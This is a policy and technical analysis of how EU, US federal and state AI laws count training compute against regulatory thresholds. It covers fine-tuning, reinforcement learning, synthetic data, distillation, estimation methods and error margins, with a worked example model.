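President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" that the state laws now use, but it did not specify whether fine-tuning or any other later stage counted toward its 10^26 reporting threshold. That threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Because the order had no rule on fine-tuning, it could be unclear which threshold applied. Suppose a developer trained a model on ordinary text with 5 × 10^24 operations and then fine-tuned it on DNA sequences with 2 × 10^23. If both stages were counted together, the data was mostly text, so the 10^26 threshold applied and the model was far below it. If the fine-tuning was counted separately, its data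 was primarily biological and it exceeded the 10^23 threshold.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. Companies would have reported every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department defined training to cover pre-training and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. This resolved the executive order's main ambiguity about which stages of training count.

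But the proposal applied the threshold to a training run, while the executive order had applied it to a model. If a company pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it had arguably conducted two runs, each below the threshold. California would add them together. The department could have clarified this in a final rule but never issued one, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

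The third text, the Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the parameters of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26. Its counting rule was the clearest of the three federal texts. It included pre-training and later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data.

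Even so, the rule did not mention synthetic data. A strict official could have counted the compute used to generate it, because generating text is not quite the same as collecting it. An exporter could have answered that the department meant to exclude all data preparation. The question was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

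As of December 2026, no federal rule specifies how AI developers must count training compute for a safety or reporting duty. The FRONTIER Act would do so, but it is still a bill. One federal compute threshold appears to remain in force, in a Treasury Department rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies. Since January 2025, the rule has prohibited certain investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data is primarily biological. It also requires notification of some investments when the system is trained with more than 10^23 operations.

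The Treasury rule binds investors, who must make a reasonable inquiry into the models of the company they plan to invest in. Its threshold uses the executive order's phrase about the quantity of computing power used in training, but doesn't list which stages of training count. An American fund may therefore have to judge a Chinese developer's total from outside, with less guidance than the EU would give that developer if it sold the same model in Europe.

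### The rules compared

In the table, "silent" means that the text does not address the point. Illinois has the same counting sentence as California.

| Rule | Stages | Cumulation | Type of operation | Guidance on counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Pre-training, fine-tuning, private synthetic data and other work that adds capabilities | Training behind reused or merged parameters counts; a teacher's own training does not | Floating-point | Detailed but non-binding Commission guidelines |
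| California SB 53 (in force) | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications; silent on synthetic data | Earlier training of the same model counts; a developer is covered only for computing it used or intends to use; silent on teachers | Integer or floating-point | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, but companies acting in concert can count as one | Integer or floating-point | None in the act; a state office may adopt rules |
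| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version (replaced) | Silent on operations; cost test covers the final training run only | Silent on adding operations; separate cost test for distilled models | "Computational operations", with integer and floating-point as examples | Pricing method for the cost test only |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Silent | Silent | Integer or floating-point | None; left to the Commerce Department |
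| Commerce reporting proposal, 2024 (never final) | Pre-training and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning; silent on synthetic data | Silent on whether separate runs add up | "Computational operations", with integer and floating-point as examples | A definition of training |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 (not enforced) | Pre-training and later training, but not collecting or curating data; silent on synthetic data | Later training of the same model counts; silent on teachers | Mathematical operations | A short technical note |

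## How much does the choice of training stages change one model's total?

A few years ago, the choice of stages made little difference to a model's total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, so counting only pre-training would have missed at most a tenth. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, and two counting rules can now give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of two or more.

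### Pre-training's shrinking share

The estimate comes from a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind. The article criticises the usual method of adding up only pre-training and post-training compute, which Epoch also uses for its own published estimates. It argues that this method omits work such as generating data, and that operations in one stage may improve a model more than operations in another. A model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing time available when it is used, which no count of training compute can include.

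Ordinary fine-tuning still takes little compute compared with pre-training. For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues assume training examples of about 1,000 tokens. Each example then takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 1,000, or about 2.4 × 10^15 operations. They also assume 9,000 steps of 16,000 examples each, which brings fine-tuning to 3.5 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of pre-training. Some stages take far less compute. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Erben and colleagues estimate that the stage that taught it to prefer better answers over worse ones took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of pre-training.

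Teaching a model to reason takes much more compute. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning that taught DeepSeek's R1-Zero to reason used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. For the closely related R1, Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of total training compute. That is a slightly larger share, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was about a sixth of the two stages combined. Epoch's best guess is that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, the model Epoch assumes o1 started from.

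These shares were rising quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training would catch up in about half a year. Growth in reasoning training must slow after that, because both stages use the same supply of chips, but Epoch expected it to become the majority of the total soon. In April 2025, the AI Office still described pre-training as the "vast majority" of cumulative compute. Most developers don't publish a breakdown by stage, so the best-documented figures are from 2025 and may understate the share of reinforcement learning in newer models.

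The compute used to generate synthetic data varies even more between models. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it was about a quarter of the compute used for pre-training. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, because phi-4 is known for its unusually large share of synthetic data. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing text, and the developers of Kimi K2 had models build whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. It is unclear how much of this work counts as "synthetic data generation" under the EU recital. Reward models add further compute, which nobody has estimated well. Developers may generate millions of responses to train one.

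In distillation, the teacher's original training can take many times more compute than the student's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Adding the teacher's training would raise DistilBERT's total more than thirtyfold. Developers train current students for much longer, so the ratio is usually smaller. But distillation is now routine at the largest companies. Meta used it for the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models, with the much larger Behemoth as the teacher.

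Even if a rule includes all these stages, it is unclear whether an operation in one should count as much as an operation in another. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 77%. Part of o1's gain came from thinking for longer when it answered, and reasoning training only works well on a strong pre-trained model. Even so, Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the score. The plain sum that all the laws use may therefore understate what a model with heavy reasoning training can do, but there is no accepted way to weight the stages differently.

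### Proposed rules for fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

Some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to the compute total counted by law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several of them and proposes rules that would bring the resulting models back under the law. The paper was written while the Biden order was still in force and before the European Commission published its annex. Later texts have closed some of the gaps it found.

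They read the Biden order as silent on fine-tuning, which is a better reading than Epoch AI's description of it as counting pre-training and post-training together. They thought fine-tuning probably counted under the EU rules, though the word "cumulative" might exclude trivial amounts.

One proposal would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The minimum is meant to exclude routine adjustments. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far more than a regulator could follow.

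The 15% figure comes from scaling laws. In experiments for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, chance alone changed prediction error by about 1%. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. They assume that error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2% fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

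That calculation describes the effect of more pre-training, and it fits reasoning training badly. If the estimate for o1 is right, its reasoning training took less than 10% of pre-training compute, so the rule would have ignored a stage that greatly improved the model. The rule also creates a jump in the total. For a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning with 1.3 × 10^25 would not count, while 1.4 × 10^25 would count in full and bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26. One of their illustrations is also wrong on their own terms. They place a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold, but the model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to reach that threshold.

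Pistillo and Villalobos use "model reuse" to mean distillation and related methods, in which a trained model (the teacher) helps to train a new one (the student). They found no rule on it in the Biden order or the AI Act, and suggest two. The law could cover a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, whatever the student's own total. Or it could set a lower threshold for students, to reflect the compute that a teacher saves. They estimate that a teacher cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, which would give thresholds of 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

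The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Some of it compares model sizes. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that doesn't show how much compute an equally good small model would need without a teacher. In the direct comparison, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained the ordinary way, a 2.5-fold saving. A tenfold cut in the threshold would therefore also cover distilled models that had gained much less from their teachers.

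In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, so the larger model starts out partly trained. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collect, this used 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to account for the largest savings.

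They also found it unclear whether the Biden order added the original model's training compute to the expansion's. The EU and California probably both add the two amounts now, but neither adjusts for the compute saved. A rule that did would be of a different kind, because the regulator would have to estimate how much compute the developer would have needed with another technique, and revise that estimate as techniques improved.

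### An example model

In this invented example with round numbers, a developer pre-trains a new model from fresh parameters on 4 × 10^13 (40 trillion) tokens. The model uses 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) parameters for each token. The developer's older, larger model, the teacher, wrote 1.5 × 10^13 of the pre-training tokens and uses 10^12 parameters for each token. The developer has not released the tokens that the teacher wrote.

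| Work | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | Assumed | 0.2 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | Assumed: 2.0 × 10^25 to generate answers, 1.0 × 10^25 to train on them | 3.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Teacher writes synthetic data | 2 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
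| Teacher's own training | Assumed | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |

The largest total is nearly five times the smallest. More than half of the largest total comes from training the teacher model, which was finished before work on the new model began.

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes 4 × 10^11 operations and training on it takes 1.2 × 10^12. The model therefore generates about 50 trillion tokens of answers and trains on roughly 8 trillion, or one in six. Training on the synthetic data accounts for 1.8 × 10^25 operations of the pre-training total, but generating that data took 3.0 × 10^25 because the teacher is five times the student's size.

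Generating the synthetic data would have taken more compute if the developer had kept only some of it, such as one token in four. The teacher would then have generated 60 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is as many as the teacher's whole training run used, and the EU would count all of them.

### Which total each law supports

Every total in the example is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU presumes systemic risk even if the developer counts only pre-training. The choice of stages changes only the figure that the developer reports. The European Commission (2025) would expect 1.1 × 10^26, because its guidelines include private synthetic data but not the teacher's training. The developer would probably have to notify the Commission before knowing that figure. In its 2025 working paper, the AI Office expected developers to estimate pre-training compute before the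 main run began and to notify if pre-training alone would exceed the threshold.

The American threshold of 10^26 falls in the middle of the example's totals.

| Total | What it includes | Legal support | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10^25 | Pre-training | No law in force; one reading of the revoked Biden order | No |
| 8.0 × 10^25 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well | The most natural reading of the state laws and the FRONTIER Act | No |
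| 1.1 × 10^26 | The teacher's writing as well | The Commission's guidelines; a weaker reading of the state laws | Yes |
| 2.3 × 10^26 | The teacher's own training as well | None; a research proposal | Yes |

Under current state law, developers cannot rely on the pre-training figure alone because post-training counts too, as Cooley warns developers in New York. In the example, post-training adds two-thirds to the pre-training total, but the combined total is still a fifth below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would have to grow from 3.0 × 10^25 to more than 5.0 × 10^25 operations for the model to cross the threshold.

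A developer might argue that only parameter updates count, and leave out the 2.0 × 10^25 operations used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. This would reduce the model's total from 8.0 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25. The state laws probably don't allow this, but it makes no difference here because both totals are below their 10^26 threshold.

The treatment of synthetic data decides whether the example counts as a frontier model under state law. Its total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 only if a regulator counts the compute the teacher used to write the data as part of the new model's original training run. That reading is possible but strained, since the teacher wrote the data before the run. If a court accepted it, the example would be a frontier model, but by a narrow margin. If the teacher had written 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the total would be exactly 10^26, and the laws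 apply only above that figure.

The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for this argument. Its counting rule ends with "other substantial modification". The bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Writing data for a model that doesn't yet exist clearly doesn't fit that definition. The Commerce Department would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, but the criteria would have to follow the definition.

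The 2.3 × 10^26 total follows from a proposal by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) and has no basis in current law. Their paper, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposes counting all the compute a developer uses in the work that leads to its final system, including the training of teacher models, out of concern about what they call the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million training budget leaves out the cost of training R1. They cited the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting teachers, but the final version excludes a teacher's training.

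The approach Erben and colleagues recommended to the Commission would give a lower total, 8.0 × 10^25, because it counts the compute used to generate answers in reinforcement learning but not the compute used to generate the teacher's reusable text.

The invented model uses more reinforcement learning and synthetic data than the models with published estimates. Suppose instead that fine-tuning takes 1% of pre-training compute, reinforcement learning 20% as in R1-Zero, and synthetic data 25% as in phi-4. The same pre-training run would then total 5.8 × 10^25 operations under the usual reading of state law and 7.0 × 10^25 with synthetic data included, both below the threshold. With those proportions, counting synthetic data would put the model over the threshold only if pre-training took between about 6.8 × 10^25 and 8.3 × 10^25 operations. This fairly narrow range would widen if developers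 generated more data.

### When one teacher serves many students

Developers rarely train a large teacher model for only one student, so if each student's total includes the teacher's training, the same operations can be counted in many totals. Including the teacher's training seems reasonable when considering a single student.

Suppose the developer in the example trains five such students on the same synthetic data. Training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, writing the data takes 3.0 × 10^25, and training all five students takes 4.0 × 10^26, for a total of 5.5 × 10^26. If every student's total includes the data and the teacher's training, the five totals add up to 1.15 × 10^27. Adding the teacher's total brings the sum to 1.27 × 10^27, more than twice the computation that took place.

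The EU's method double-counts on a smaller scale. Each student's total includes the full 3.0 × 10^25 operations for data that the teacher generated only once, so the six totals add up to 6.7 × 10^26. Excluding the operations for reusable data, as Erben and colleagues propose, would avoid the double-counting.

Double counting is a limited problem because these laws test each model separately and never add a developer's models together. Each student also learned from the whole teacher, not a fifth of it. Small students are a bigger problem. If the teacher's training counted, a student trained with only 10^23 operations would have a total above 1.2 × 10^26. Every student of that teacher would exceed the American threshold, however weak it was and however little compute its own training used.

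Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this but make the totals unstable. With five students, each would be assigned 3.0 × 10^25 operations for the teacher's training and the data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. With eight, each student's total would be 9.9 × 10^25. The first student could therefore be above the threshold at release and drop below it months later because the developer had trained more models. If the teacher also answers customers' questions, someone would have to decide what share of its training compute to assign to that use. An equal split would also be arbitrary because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably measure how much a teacher's training improves the data it produces.

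A law can cover a student model because of its teacher without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Under the first rule that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for model reuse, the example model would be covered because its teacher exceeded 10^26 operations, whatever its own total. New York's original act, since replaced, worked in a similar way but exempted students whose training cost fell below a $5 million minimum, as Alston & Bird describe. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the example student's own training would cost about $111 million, well above that minimum. The student trained with 10^23 operations would cost about $139,000 and be exempt.

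Any rule that depends on the teacher also requires information about it, which a developer may not have if another company trained the model. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training models on preferences, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. Casper and colleagues would accept estimates, as the AI Office proposed for synthetic data, and would exempt the training of open models that a developer obtains for free. If the teacher in the example were another company's open model, the total under their broad approach would fall from 2.3 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26, which would still include the compute the developer used to run the teacher. They suggest that regulators might withhold the exemption from a developer that had released the open model itself within about the previous six months.

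A teacher model isn't always trained before its student. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3 and also used R1 to improve V3. If V3's total included all of R1's compute, V3's own pre-training would count twice unless DeepSeek removed the overlap. Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models alongside its teacher, a method called codistillation, in which the same forward passes can help train both models. A rule that excludes the teacher's training but counts the generation of its outputs doesn't settle whether those passes count toward the student's total.

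Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models, though they leave the details open. A family total would count the shared teacher and its data once, giving 5.5 × 10^26 for the teacher and five students in the example. But the total would also grow with every model the developer added, so a company with many modest models could exceed 10^26 without training a large one. Lawmakers would need a different threshold for families.

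## How much do estimation methods change the total?

Once developers know which stages to count, they must estimate the number of operations, either from records of the chips they used or from the model's design and data. Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre and the Commission's annex both describe these methods, but the annex lets developers use any method that is accurate enough. No American law that puts safety or reporting duties on AI developers prescribes a method.

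The choice of estimation method can change the total as much as some of the disputes over which training stages count. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 models with enough published information to try both. A developer with its own records should see a smaller difference.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

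C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that peak that the run achieves (utilization). If the number of chips changes, the developer calculates compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Suppose the example model's pre-training run used 20,000 chips for 6.0 × 10^6 seconds, or about 69 days. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it. The total is 20,000 × (6.0 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

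This method works for any training technique, but it doesn't show what the operations were for. A developer that runs evaluations on the same chips as training has to separate the two, but monitoring software can't reliably divide one chip's utilization between several programs. The method also fails if a law counts work on hardware the developer can't see, such as when another company's model generates data over the internet.

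Utilization is usually the weakest input. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models, so a developer that guesses could be wrong by a factor of three. The European Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. In one, an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours comes to 1.08 × 10^23 operations, which is just above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models but would be just below it at 45% utilization.

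Measured chip utilization can be much lower than the Commission's 50%. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 21% for the pre-training of an Italian language model, 14% for a stage on long texts and 8% for a later stage on selected data. The paper's total for these stages is 5.7 × 10^22 operations, which is below the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose AI models. At 50% utilization, the same chip-hours would give about 1.4 × 10^23, which is above it.

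The annex also doesn't define utilization precisely. Engineers use the word both for the share of peak speed spent on the arithmetic the model requires and for a share that also includes repeated work. Monitoring software often shows the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs less than half the operations it could.

A mix-up of this kind may have inflated the totals in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models for legal and other professional work. The report applies the annex's formula to the further training of existing models and gets 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger of the two models. For the longest stage, it uses a utilization of 85%, far above the normal range.

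The smaller model appears to build on a model with 35 billion parameters, and the dataset for this stage had 200 billion tokens. By the rule of 6, one pass through the data takes at most 4.2 × 10^22 operations, even if every parameter is active for every token. The hardware formula gave 8.3 × 10^22, about twice as much. Repeated work could explain some of the gap, but the 85% figure probably measures something other than useful arithmetic. The discrepancy makes no legal difference here, because even if the hardware ran at peak speed, the larger model's further training would come to only 7.1 × 10^23 operations, far below 10^25.

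That comparison with peak speed is a useful shortcut, because a developer whose whole total is below a threshold at 100% utilization doesn't need to know the real figure. It doesn't help in the example, where the peak-speed total for pre-training alone is 1.2 × 10^26.

### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For many language models, this reduces to the rule of 6:

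C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the example model, the formula gives 4.8 × 10^25, the same as the hardware-based estimate.

A developer can use this method to assign operations to each stage, which helps when a law counts only some stages. But many companies keep parameter and token counts secret, so regulators and other outsiders can't easily check the result.

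*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training AI models, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 operations per parameter per token. For the example model, that gives a total of 4.0 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The factor falls to about 4 for parameters kept fixed during fine-tuning, because the computer doesn't have to calculate changes to them.

Developers can use software to count the operations in a pass instead, but the software may miss some. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had to recalculate its totals because its counting tool had left out part of the attention computation, which relates the items in an input to one another.

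The two methods can agree without independently confirming the total. Developers often calculate utilization by dividing the operations the model's architecture requires by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. Putting that utilization into the hardware formula returns the architecture-based total. The hardware estimate is a check only if the utilization comes from a separate measurement of the chips.

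### Conventions that raise or lower the total

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example model's pre-training run.

| Change | Assumption | Total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% utilization, or 6 operations per parameter per token | 4.8 × 10^25 | |
| Lower utilization | 35% | 4.2 × 10^25 | Down |
| Count a repeated forward pass | 8 operations per parameter per token | 6.4 × 10^25 | Up |
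| Ignore utilization | Chips run at peak speed throughout | 1.2 × 10^26 | Up |
| Include attention | 7% more operations | 5.1 × 10^25 | Up |
| Use the wrong peak speed | 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run | 2.4 × 10^25 | Down |
| Leave out integer operations | 90% of the arithmetic uses integers | 4.8 × 10^24 | Down |
| Count inactive parameters | 10^12 parameters in all | 2.4 × 10^26 | Up |

The largest total is fifty times the smallest, but several of the totals rest on mistakes that no regulator should accept. For example, ignoring utilization counts operations that the chips never performed. Cases where a developer could defend either figure are harder.

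**Repeated forward passes.** The EU annex lets developers leave out forward passes that they repeat to save memory. The American laws measure the computing power used in training, and the chips perform these operations, so a literal reading includes them. A developer could argue that engineers normally count only the operations a model requires. In the example, the chips would run at 53% of peak speed, with 40 percentage points going to required work and 13 to repetition.

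If the developer saves memory this way in every training stage, the repetition adds a third to 6.0 × 10^25 of the 8.0 × 10^25 operations that most naturally count under state law, bringing the total to exactly 1.0 × 10^26. The other 2.0 × 10^25 operations are unaffected because they went into generating answers, which needs no backward pass.

**Rounding.** A total of exactly 10^26 isn't over the American threshold, but the example's inputs are round numbers. If the model had 201 billion parameters, its total would exceed the threshold. The annex also rounds carelessly, listing one model's calculated total of 1.663 × 10^23 as 1.6 × 10^23. That is harmless in an illustration, but a developer shouldn't report 1.04 × 10^26 as 10^26 and conclude that the law doesn't apply.

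**Number formats.** Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise, but halving the bits typically doubles a chip's speed. The annex counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree with this approach, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits.

The format still matters in the hardware formula because the peak speed and the utilization must refer to the same format. If the example run used 8-bit numbers, each chip's peak would be 2 × 10^15 and the run would take half as long. A developer that kept the 16-bit peak in the formula would report half the true total. When a chip uses more than one format and the developer can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

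Equal counting is harder to apply to experimental models that store most parameters in about one bit each and replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to 0.16 for these models. The example run would then total 1.3 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU threshold. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, and an addition counts as an operation however little energy it uses. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with their own advice to ignore precision.

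**Integer arithmetic.** The EU threshold leaves out integer operations, which the American laws count. The annex's rule on precision doesn't change this because it refers to floating-point precision. Few developers train large models mainly with integers, but many use them to run finished models more cheaply. In the example, the developer used 5.0 × 10^25 operations to generate text. If these were all integer operations, a literal reading would cut the EU total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 6.0 × 10^25. The Commission would probably object that this defeats the purpose of the count, but the Act's definition supports the developer's reading.

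Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should count. The annex has no separate formula for these models. It gives the rule of 6 only for "dense" models, which use every parameter, and defines P as the total number of parameters. However, its general method of counting the operations in each pass gives the right answer for sparse models.

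The Italian model has 16 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 gives 4.5 × 10^22 operations with active parameters and 2.4 × 10^23 with all of them, so the choice of parameter count determines whether the estimate exceeds the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Ciarfaglia and colleagues reported a hardware-based figure much closer to the lower estimate. They still treat the model as general-purpose, which the guidelines allow because the threshold is only indicative.

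Sparsity can also distort the hardware-based method. Some chips run faster when half of the parameters in each small group are zero, and manufacturers advertise a separate peak speed for this, twice the ordinary one. A developer will double its total if it uses the higher speed for an ordinary run but measures utilization against the lower one.

**Attention.** *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling laws, uses a formula that includes the attention operations missing from the rule of 6:

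C = 6T × [L × (4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

Here T is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, d their width, h the width of the larger step inside each layer, V the vocabulary size and S the length of each training text in tokens. Only the attention term, 2Sd, grows with the length of the text. In a model with d = 16,000 and h = 64,000, this term adds about 6% to the computation in each layer for texts of 8,000 tokens and doubles it for texts of 128,000. A language model doesn't use comparisons with later tokens, so software that skips them needs only half of these extra operations.

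Developers have mostly trained on shorter texts, so the omission has been small. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues compare a rule-of-6 estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25. The difference could be larger in reinforcement learning, where a model may write tens of thousands of tokens to solve one problem.

The annex's test for when attention is small enough to ignore seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the text length. Every modern language model passes, since a twelfth of even a million-token text is only about 83,000. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the annex cites instead compares the text length with the width of the layers. By that test, the rule of 6 should not be applied to the model in the last example for texts of 128,000 tokens, because its width of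 16,000 is not much larger than a twelfth of the length, about 10,700.

### How much error the EU allows

The annex accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgment, it is accurate within 30% "of the reported estimate". Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. One reason the Commission gives for the margin is that compute is hard to estimate before training is complete.

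A report of 8.0 × 10^25 operations therefore allows for a true total between 5.6 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26, and the upper end is above the American threshold. The state laws have no such margin, but the technical uncertainty is the same in California as in Europe. With a 30% error either way, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 leaves it unclear whether the model exceeds the American threshold. For the EU threshold, the unclear range is about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25.

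Because the margin applies to the overall total, the error for a single stage can exceed it. In *Thomson*, utilization in the first reinforcement learning stage was 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, so the error was nearly half the estimate. But that stage was under a tenth of the total for the larger model. If all the stated utilization errors were in the same direction, they would change the total by about 17%.

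The margin also allows overestimates by a larger factor than underestimates, because it is a percentage of the reported estimate. Suppose two methods differ by the average factor of 1.4. Reporting the higher figure when the lower one is right gives an error of 29%, just inside the margin, while reporting the lower figure when the higher one is right gives an error of 40%, which is outside it.

The margin allowed for estimates doesn't change the threshold itself. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations and later finds that the total was 1.1 × 10^25, its estimate was acceptable, but the model still exceeds the EU threshold. The guidelines don't cover this case. If the developer made the first estimate in good faith, it would be reasonable for its duties to begin when it learns the true total, with no fine for the earlier period.

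### What a regulator should do near the line

A regulator could accept the developer's best estimate. This is easy to administer, but a developer with several defensible figures has an incentive to report the lowest. Alternatively, the regulator could use the top of the error range, so that a model with a reported 8.0 × 10^25 operations counts as 1.04 × 10^26. This would catch more models that actually exceed the threshold, but it would also lower the American threshold in practice to 7.7 × 10^25, a change that should be left to legislators.

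It makes more sense to ask for better evidence only when the estimate falls in the unclear range. The developer could then supply a second estimate by the other method, using a separately measured utilization, and state how it counted repeated passes, attention and number formats. After training, the developer has the chip records and the final token count, so a regulator could reasonably expect an error well below 30%. A regulator could also check whether the model performs unusually well for its reported compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest, though better algorithms or data could also explain high performance.

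For now, regulators rely heavily on the compute figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it compared, including the EU and the United States, had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

The Commission has the stronger position if a close case is unresolved, because it can designate a model below the threshold. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can therefore look at what the model does instead of arguing over the last few percent of its compute.

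California has no such alternative. To win a penalty, the state would have to show that the training exceeded 10^26 operations, which would be difficult if careful estimates fell on both sides of that number. A court might still be suspicious if a developer switched from the method it had used for earlier models to one that put its newest model just below the threshold.

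## Does the count decide which real models are regulated?

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to guess which side of a threshold a commercial model is on. In December 2026, Anthropic partly answered this question for its Claude models. Many of them appear to be so far below the American threshold that ordinary disputes over how to count compute would not bring them under state law.

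### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced what AI could do at the time. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

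One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from chip supplies and prices and posts the results on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models were pre-trained with about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov wrote that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used fewer than 10^26, which would make the old guess at least three times too high. Nesov still expects that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Anthropic has not confirmed any of these estimates.

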